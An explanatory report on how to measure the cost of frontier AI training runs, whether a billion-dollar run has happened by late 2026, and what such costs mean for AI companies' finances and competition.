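# The billion-dollar AI training run

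## What a training run is and four ways to count its cost

A billion-dollar training run is a single run that costs more than $1 billion and trains a frontier AI model, one of the most compute-intensive or most capable models of its time. In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, both expected runs of this size within about three years.

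The cost of a training run depends on what is counted. A developer may own or rent its computers, may keep using them for years after the run, and has usually spent a good deal on experiments beforehand. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Epoch AI's projection, gives two costs for training a single model, one twenty times the other. Both are reasonable, but they measure different things.

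### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The computer runs data through the model, compares the output with the right answer, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, the developer then adjusts the model on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewards it for good answers (reinforcement learning).

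Training runs on accelerator chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A fast network connects servers holding thousands of these chips into a cluster, so that all the chips can work on one model at once. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 1×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP to train.

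Developers kept making runs larger because larger runs kept producing better models. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as parameters and training data grow. More of either requires more FLOP. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the growth in pretraining from OpenAI's GPT-1 to its GPT-4 at a factor of 1,000,000. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys grew by only about 38% a year, at the rate Cottier and colleagues use, so training costs had to rise.

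### Four measures

Amortized cost is the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the energy it consumes. A cluster is still worth something when the run ends, so on this view the run should bear only the part that it used up. In the model that Cottier and colleagues built, hardware loses value because newer chips do more per dollar. They set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Value therefore falls by a factor of 10^0.14, about 1.38, every year, and a chip keeps about 72% of its price after the first. The calculation has two steps:

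Start value per chip = purchase price per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years from the hardware's availability to the start of training)

Amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (training chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

The purchase price includes the chip's share of the server and the network. A year has 8,760 hours. The 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten, which turns the loss into a yearly rate. The second line approximates an exponential decline with a straight line. Over a full year, it gives a loss of 32% of the starting value instead of the exact 28%, but the difference hardly matters for a run of a few months.

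Cloud-price cost is much simpler:

Cloud-price cost = training chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The rent already covers energy and networking, as explained in the plain-language summary *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024).

Acquisition cost is the price of buying the whole cluster the model trains on. Development cost is the cost of the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model, plus the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay.

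A hypothetical example shows how much the four methods differ. Suppose a developer buys 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, including networking, and a year later trains a model on them for 90 days. The run uses 43.2 million chip-hours. By the first day of the run, each chip is worth about $21,730.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 20,000 × $30,000 | $600 million |
| Amortized | $21,730 × (43.2 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | about $35 million, plus perhaps $3 million for energy |
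| Cloud-price | 43.2 million × $2 | about $86 million |
| Development | 2.2 × $38 million for all compute, with staff at 29–49% of the total | about $120–160 million |

The energy figure and the development row use averages and ranges from the study. Which row matters depends on who is training the model. A newcomer that wants to train such a model on its own hardware needs $600 million. For a company that already has the cluster and will train several more models on it, each model costs far less.

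### What the study found for real models

Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models. Each was released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. They also collected 142 records of purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware. Google has never sold its TPUs, so they estimated a price of roughly $5,000 a chip, a middle value between an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

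GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, was the most expensive model on the list. Its amortized cost was $40 million, and its hardware cost $800 million to acquire. At that ratio, a run with an amortized cost of $1 billion would need a $20 billion cluster, and a run on a $1 billion cluster would have an amortized cost of $50 million. These figures are approximate because the ratio depends on the age of the hardware and the length of the run. Cloud-price figures were on average about twice as high as amortized ones. The amortized cost of frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and extending that trend gave the projection of $1 billion by the start of 2027.

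The growth rate is more reliable than any single dollar figure. For a model trained on GPUs, the 90% interval around an amortized estimate runs from 0.3 to 4 times its value, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The interval for acquisition cost is narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from chip prices and chip-hours. The depreciation rate matters less. Using 0.10 instead of 0.14 lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and using 0.18 raises them by 10%. Faster depreciation reduces the hardware's value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during it, and the two effects partly cancel.

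Very few developers have published both how much computing they used and what it cost, so the researchers could check their estimates against only two models, both small by frontier standards. For BLOOM, an open research model, the project's funding implies that the final training run cost about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate was about $0.8 million and the cloud-price estimate about $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta logged a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or nearly $2 million. The cloud-price estimate for that run was 25% too low and the amortized estimate 65% too low.

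Cottier and colleagues still recommend amortized cost, arguing that frontier developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates well below the public ones. That argument fits Google better than OpenAI, which according to Epoch AI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and bought its computing from cloud companies. For a company that rents its chips, multiplying chip-hours by the negotiated rate comes closest to what it actually paid, since the cloud provider bears the depreciation.

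The team also estimated development cost for four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Research staff, including their equity, made up 29–49% of it, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19–33%. GPT-4's amortized hardware cost came to $90 million, counting experiments as well as the final run. The staff figures are uncertain because the researchers worked from contributor lists in technical papers, with 284 names for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, and had to guess how much of each person's time the project took.

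Company accounts provide a rough check on the staff share. According to figures Epoch AI compiled for parts of 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute, which is all the computing a company uses for research and training rather than for serving users. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute. Staff made up 25% of the combined total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are a little below the study's range, even though the staff figures include employees who do no research.

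All of these estimates leave out some costs. Cottier and colleagues did not count the cost of acquiring training data, the parts of the data center beyond the cluster itself, such as the building, or interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware.

### From dollars to FLOP

Converting a budget into FLOP takes a price per chip-hour, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the share of that peak a run achieves in practice:

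FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, $1 billion rents 500 million chip-hours and buys about 6×10^26 FLOP. Both assumptions could easily be off. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses rents of $1.50 to $3.00 and a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining, and the extremes of those ranges give anything from 1.8×10^26 to 8.3×10^26 FLOP for the same money. The conversion also assumes that the $1 billion is a cloud-price cost. If it is an amortized cost, it corresponds to roughly twice as many FLOP, based on the average gap between the two measures. Some laws impose duties above a set number of FLOP, and converting those thresholds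 into dollars involves the same uncertainty.

### The final run's share of R&D compute

Denain and Wu used the same formula in reverse, from FLOP to dollars, to find what share of a company's R&D compute spending goes to final training runs. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that a model generates), and unreleased models.

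Over twelve months, MiniMax spent a total of $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. These figures come from documents the two Chinese companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched that spending with the models released in a window one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. They then drew prices, utilization rates and missing FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times.

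The error bars are wide. MiniMax's Hailuo 02, a video model, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and it makes up much of the company's total. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound because the spending total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The article also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make those runs more expensive.

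Epoch AI took the OpenAI figure from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter of the year was still a forecast. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made research compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Had it assumed four, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. The largest of those runs was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The low values together give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Neither combination is likely, but even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of $5 billion. The estimates aren't reliable to the decimal, but it seems safe to conclude that final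 runs took less than half of the money.

In FLOP their share would be somewhat larger than in dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long, well-prepared run does.

These shares imply that a company's R&D compute is between 4 and 10 times the compute for its final runs. In the earlier study, Cottier and colleagues estimated development cost by assuming that all the compute for a model comes to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run's, with a median of 2.2. Some of the gap exists because a company's R&D compute includes basic research and abandoned projects that belong to no particular model. But the evidence for the older multiple came from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general infrastructure, all before the end of 2022, and that multiple is probably too low for a frontier developer now. At OpenAI's 2024 share, $1 billion of final runs would go with about $10 billion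 of R&D compute.

Company-wide bills therefore reach the billions well before any single run does, and they don't give the price of a run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to R&D.

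### Cases that strain the definition

Developers often build several products on one pretrained base model. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a base model costs $700 million, a first release adds $200 million of reinforcement learning, and a second release continues from the first with another $200 million. The computing behind the second release totals $1.1 billion, though no single stage cost more than $700 million. For company totals, Epoch AI counts the base once and assigns each of OpenAI's o-series models between 1% and 30% of the base's compute. Cottier and colleagues also left out fine-tuned versions of models already on their list. Both rules prevent double counting in a sum or a trend. For the cost of one model, counting the whole lineage seems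 better, since nobody could have made the second release without paying for the base, but the figure should then be labeled "cumulative".

Reinforcement learning used to add too little to the cost of a training run to matter. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then new techniques made post-training more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, as a result, companies put their compute into improving models they had already pretrained for about a year.

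A developer's final training run can use less compute than its previous one even as its total development compute rises, as probably happened with GPT-5. GPT-5's final run, including post-training, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

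Long reinforcement learning also makes FLOP a less reliable guide to a run's dollar cost. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. At 10% utilization instead of 35%, $1 billion buys fewer than 2×10^26 FLOP instead of 6×10^26. Such a run could cost more than $1 billion and still have a modest FLOP count.

A developer may train a large model mainly to write synthetic data for a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the small model's cost should then include the cost of training the large one. If the developer released both, adding the large model's cost to the small one's would count the same money twice. If the large model stayed inside the company, excluding its cost would leave out most of what the developer spent to make the small one.

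A run whose model is never released is even harder to classify. Denain and Wu count it as R&D, along with experiments, so a company could spend $1 billion on a single run without adding anything to its recorded spending on final training runs. If the company released the model a year later, that $1 billion would move from R&D to final training runs with no new spending. Until then, outsiders would probably not know about the run, since their estimates start with models that developers have announced. Cottier and colleagues accordingly limit their projection to the most expensive *publicly announced* model.

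## The forecasts of a billion-dollar run and whether one has happened

The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, cost about $490 million. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is so large that one of its runs has probably passed $1 billion at rental prices, but no published figure for a single model confirms this.

### Epoch AI's extrapolation

The projection by Cottier and colleagues takes one line of arithmetic, starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, 3.8 years before the start of 2027:

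$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The same formula reaches $1 billion in mid-November 2026. The 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The low end moves the date to early November 2027, and the high end moves it to late March 2026.

That interval leaves out the uncertainty in GPT-4's cost, which affects the date more. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from the low estimate of $12 million, they reach $1 billion in spring 2028. From the high estimate of $160 million, they would have reached it in spring 2025.

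The growth rate also depends on which models are included. Without the models trained on Google's TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave a similar rate when quoted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). He said compute needs grew fourfold a year, partly offset by a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency. Starting from $40 million, costs that triple each year reach $1 billion in early 2026. Epoch AI's median projection at the time was $140 billion by 2030, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

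Costs reach $1 billion about a year sooner when measured at cloud prices. If the average twofold gap between the measures holds for GPT-4, it cost about $80 million at cloud prices. Costs on this measure grew 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate $80 million would reach $1 billion in December 2025. Cottier and colleagues themselves wrote that costs might pass $1 billion before 2027 because their absolute figures could be too low.

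### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei expected the milestone to come at least two years earlier than the central projection. In August 2023, according to Meyer, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, evidently from the same year, he said the most expensive existing models cost about $100 million, "plus or minus a factor of 2". He thought several companies would have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and that models costing several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", would appear in 2025.

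By April 2024, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had moved his date for the larger figure back somewhat. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes him telling Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that models then in training, for release later that year or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and that costs in 2025 and 2026 would be "more towards $5 or $10 billion".

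On June 26, 2024, in a podcast from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Dario Amodei said, "There are models in training today that are more like a billion." He expected the cost to reach $10 billion or $100 billion "in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Late that year he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that runs already cost around $1 billion. According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, he guessed that they would cost a few billion in 2025 and possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and he expected companies to aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

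Amodei didn't define "cost" in any of these remarks. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, but he more likely meant cloud-price cost, which is also the reading more favorable to his forecasts. The $100 million he gave for existing models is closest to GPT-4's cloud-price cost of about $80 million, and to the "more than" $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for that model. Anthropic also rents nearly all of its hardware, so a rental bill is the cost that Amodei, its chief executive, would normally see. He can't have meant acquisition cost, since GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, but his margin of "factor two or three" is wide enough to include GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million.

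### The most expensive run on record

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on details about the earlier Grok 3 and xAI's often vague public statements. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour, the median cost estimate is $490 million. Epoch AI also got $490 million by spreading the purchase price of the chips over the time they take to become outdated, taking the run's share, and adding the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

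Both methods use the same figure for chip-hours, which may be too low, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. To perform 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, H100s would need a utilization of 57% in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining. At 35%, the run would have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million to rent. Alternatively, xAI may have used a lower-precision format, in which the chips run faster, or the FLOP figure may be too high.

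The second method also differs from the amortized cost in the 2024 study. If each chip cost $30,000, including its share of the network, and the run began two years after the H100 came out, the study's formula gives about $140 million for the hardware and $180 million with electricity. At $50,000 a chip, the total is about $280 million. The projection implies roughly $300 million for July 2025, so Grok 4 was either well above the trend or somewhat below it, depending on how one counts depreciation.

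The most expensive known training run has since fallen behind the central projection. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database. The latest figure, for July 2026, is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year, the central estimate, would have brought the record to about $740 million by then, and growth of 2.0-fold, the bottom of the 90% interval, to about $400 million. The record is therefore near the bottom of the projected range.

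Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The geometric midpoints of its assumed ranges give 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at $2.12 an hour each, or about $390 million. GPT-4.5 is the best candidate for the kind of model Amodei described as "in training" in mid-2024. Models from his own company, Anthropic, were much cheaper. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

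From 2020 until Grok 4, the training compute of frontier language models grew about fivefold a year. Another seventeen months at that pace would have produced a run almost ten times the size of Grok 4 by December 2026. Outsiders have not identified a run that large, either because developers slowed the growth of single runs or because they no longer publish enough to reveal one.

### What company spending implies

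One can estimate spending on final training runs indirectly by multiplying total compute spending by the share that goes to R&D, then by the share of R&D spending that goes to final runs.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which is running finished models for users. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, an R&D share of 60%. The table's 2026 figure for Anthropic is the sum of the $8.9 billion it spent in the first half of the year and the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for the third quarter. For the final runs' share of R&D, the table uses the lowest and highest figures Denain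 and Wu found, 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and 22.6% for MiniMax.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Assumed R&D share | All final runs at 9.6% | All final runs at 22.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | 50% | $0.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | about $50 billion | 50% | $2.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
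| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | about $19 billion | 60% | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |

The last two columns are totals for every final run the company paid for in the period, and both companies train several models a year. At the 9.6% share, a single OpenAI run passes $1 billion in 2026 only if it takes at least 42% of the total. That seems likely, since GPT-4.5 took about $390 million of the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, or around 80%. The case for Anthropic is much weaker, because it would have had to spend nearly all of the $1.1 billion on one model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, mentions several recent models, including Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 as well as Fable.

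The other assumptions could change the result by a factor of about two. If serving users took two thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2026 instead of half, its final runs would total $1.6 billion. If the final runs' share of R&D had halved since 2024, they would total $1.2 billion, and a single run would need more than 80% of that to reach $1 billion. The result also depends on timing, because part of the 2026 spending is for models that will come out in 2027.

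OpenAI had enough chips for a billion-dollar run, which would use 500 million H100-hours at a rental price of $2 per hour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 equaled 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). A tenth of that capacity would finish the run in four months.

Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but no price for a model.

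### Why the trend could bend

A run costs more if it uses more chips or if it lasts longer, and there is an economic limit to how long it should last. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much per dollar each year. A developer that starts early is stuck with older methods and chips, while one that waits gets better ones but has less time before the same release date. In a simple model, a run lasting L years achieves useful training in proportion to

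L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's median (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). A longer run would do worse than a shorter one that started later.

Frontier training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027 on that trend, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, only more chips can make a run larger. If clusters kept growing at their old pace, cost growth would drop from 2.4-fold to about 1.7-fold a year. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters. Since the median date is after the projected billion-dollar crossing, the limit probably doesn't explain why the record hasn't risen since 2025.

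A better explanation is that developers moved money into experiments and post-training, which probably made GPT-5's final run smaller than GPT-4.5's. This shift also makes the 9.6% share from 2024 an unreliable basis for 2026 estimates. Because reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP, a run could cost more than $1 billion without breaking Grok 4's compute record.

Secrecy could produce the same flat record by hiding costs from outsiders. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some of the models in its database, and Poleg warns that the highest estimate can change as Epoch adds more.

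### Where each measure and forecast stands

Measured by the cost of acquiring the cluster, training runs passed $1 billion in 2024 at the latest. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster is 40,000 H100s, which comes to $1.2 billion at $30,000 each. GPT-4's cluster may have passed $1 billion earlier, since its estimated cost is $800 million with an interval that extends to $1.6 billion. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of $35 billion, although that includes more than the chips.

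The cost of developing a single model very probably passed $1 billion in 2025. Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million. Multiplying that by 2.2, the median ratio of a model's total compute to that of its final run, gives about $1.1 billion before staff pay. With the lowest ratio, 1.2, the total including staff pay would be between $830 million and $1.15 billion.

A billion-dollar run at OpenAI in 2026 is likely but unconfirmed when cost is measured at cloud prices. It is less certain by amortized cost, which is usually about half as much. Halving OpenAI's $2.4 billion leaves $1.2 billion for all of its final runs, so a single run would need more than 80% of that to reach $1 billion. GPT-4.5's share was about that large, so a run could have reached $1 billion by this measure, but there is little reason to be confident that one did.

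The date by which Cottier and colleagues forecast a billion-dollar run is still a few weeks away. Their projection has the right order of magnitude, and the highest known training cost is low but within their range. But the forecast covers only publicly announced models, and if OpenAI has released a billion-dollar model without disclosing its cost, it may remain unclear well past January whether the forecast was right.

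Amodei forecast billion-dollar models too early. On the available evidence, his 2023 forecast that several companies would have them in 2024 did not come true, and Anthropic's flagship of early 2025 cost a small fraction of $1 billion. His mid-2024 statements hold up better. He put existing models within a factor of three of $1 billion, and the $390 million figure for GPT-4.5 falls within that margin. The high end of Epoch AI's assumptions exceeds $1 billion. The $10 billion model he thought possible by 2025 clearly did not arrive, as OpenAI's entire compute budget that year was about $17 billion. A $5 billion run in 2026 would need almost everything OpenAI spent on final runs, even at the 22.6% share. The $100 billion he mentioned for as late as 2027 is twice what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026.

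## What the cost implies for investment and for who can compete

A billion-dollar run makes financial sense if the model earns the money back before a better one replaces it. Critics worry that only a handful of companies can afford a run at that price. If rivals can match a frontier model cheaply, more companies can compete, but the developer that paid $1 billion has less time to recover it.

### When a run pays for itself

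The case for the investment has four premises:

- Customers pay more for the model's output than it costs to serve them.
- The surplus lasts long enough to repay the training.
- The next model, which costs more, will earn correspondingly more.
- The developer orders roughly the right amount of computing in advance.

Dario Amodei treats each model as a separate company. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he described a model that costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion training the successor and loses $7 billion that year, even though its only finished model was a success. Amodei stressed that the numbers were stylized. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length an earlier version, in which each model earned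 twice its training cost and Amodei left out the cost of serving users.

There is good evidence that customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, at 40% for 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of about 85%. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

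How long the surplus has to last follows from a simple formula:

Payback time in months = cost to recover ÷ (monthly revenue × gross margin)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $250 million a month at a 60% margin. It earns $150 million a month after serving costs and recovers its training cost in 6.7 months. It makes a profit of $800 million if it stays on sale for a year, but loses $100 million if a better model replaces it after six months.

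Patel thought the real window might be shorter still. A company that stopped training would profit for two months, he said, and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. In the example, two months bring in only $300 million. But a base model can stay in use after the first product built on it is gone, as GPT-4o's did, so the expensive pretraining may keep bringing in revenue.

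A more serious problem with the example is that it charges the model only for its final run. Sales have to cover the rest of R&D compute too. At a 60% margin, and with final runs taking the share they did at MiniMax (22.6%) or OpenAI (9.6%), the revenue a model needs rises steeply:

| Cost to recover | Amount | Monthly revenue needed over 12 months | Monthly revenue needed over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
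| Final run only | $1 billion | $139 million | $278 million |
| All R&D compute, final runs at 22.6% | $4.4 billion | $615 million | $1.2 billion |
| All R&D compute, final runs at 9.6% | $10.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion |

The leading companies now earn more than these large sums. Anthropic's revenue across all its models was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or an average of $5.6 billion a month.

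Whether the next model will earn enough is harder to judge. Dubach points out that Amodei's account depends on customers valuing each improvement enough to keep the return constant while the cost of training rises tenfold. Amodei acknowledges that this could fail. If models stop getting better, developers will have paid for one very expensive run and gained nothing from it. If models keep improving until nobody can build a larger one, training costs will level off and the business will become very profitable.

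In the February interview, Amodei argued that diminishing returns would slow spending before then. He gave the example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it for training, and earns $150 billion from the other half, for a profit of $50 billion. Moving another $20 billion into training would produce a model only about 1.4 times as large, and the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also expected competition to leave some profit, as it does in a Cournot equilibrium, where a few firms each choose how much to produce and the price stays above cost. Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that they were unprofitable because each was still scaling up so fast.

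Anthropic then came close to breaking even much sooner than that exchange suggested. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes. Revenue had grown about 13.5-fold in a year, faster than spending on the next models.

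OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement showing that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and a $20.92 billion operating loss in 2025. A November 2026 Next Web report, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than the quarter's revenue. On Amodei's account, OpenAI may still be making money on each finished model, but outsiders can't check because neither company publishes revenue and training costs by model.

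### Betting on demand

Developers have to reserve data centers a year or two before they use them. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue after growing tenfold in a year. Amodei told Patel that if this growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so he could order $1 trillion of computing a year. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. By his reasoning, Anthropic would go bankrupt if it grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. He therefore bought less computing and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers.

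Amodei thinks a developer makes money in years when it underestimated demand, because customers then use computing it had meant for research. By that reasoning, Anthropic's 19% adjusted operating margin in the second quarter of 2026 may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, which is more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $67 billion. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than half from that level to match the average, before staff and other costs.

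Much of this money is due no matter how little customers buy. Kahn explains that most customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue.

A developer that orders too much computing capacity may be able to rent the surplus to a rival. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). This works when one company has misjudged its own sales, but if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, no rival will need the extra capacity.

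Growth had already slowed by the autumn. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The $67 billion average for the third quarter therefore leaves little room for growth in August and September. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August and, according to a December *Fortune* report, about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Neither slowdown has lasted long enough to establish a trend, but Amodei's warning was about being off by just one year.

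### Whether money is the limit

The largest developers clearly have the money for a single $1 billion run. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It is less clear whether these developers can finance the clusters and data centers that all their runs and products need.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed an expansion much larger than its revenue. In November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of American data centers. Investors later lent nearly that much. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders.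 If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the hardware, and Broadcom, which profits from sales of the TPUs, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with similar support from Google.

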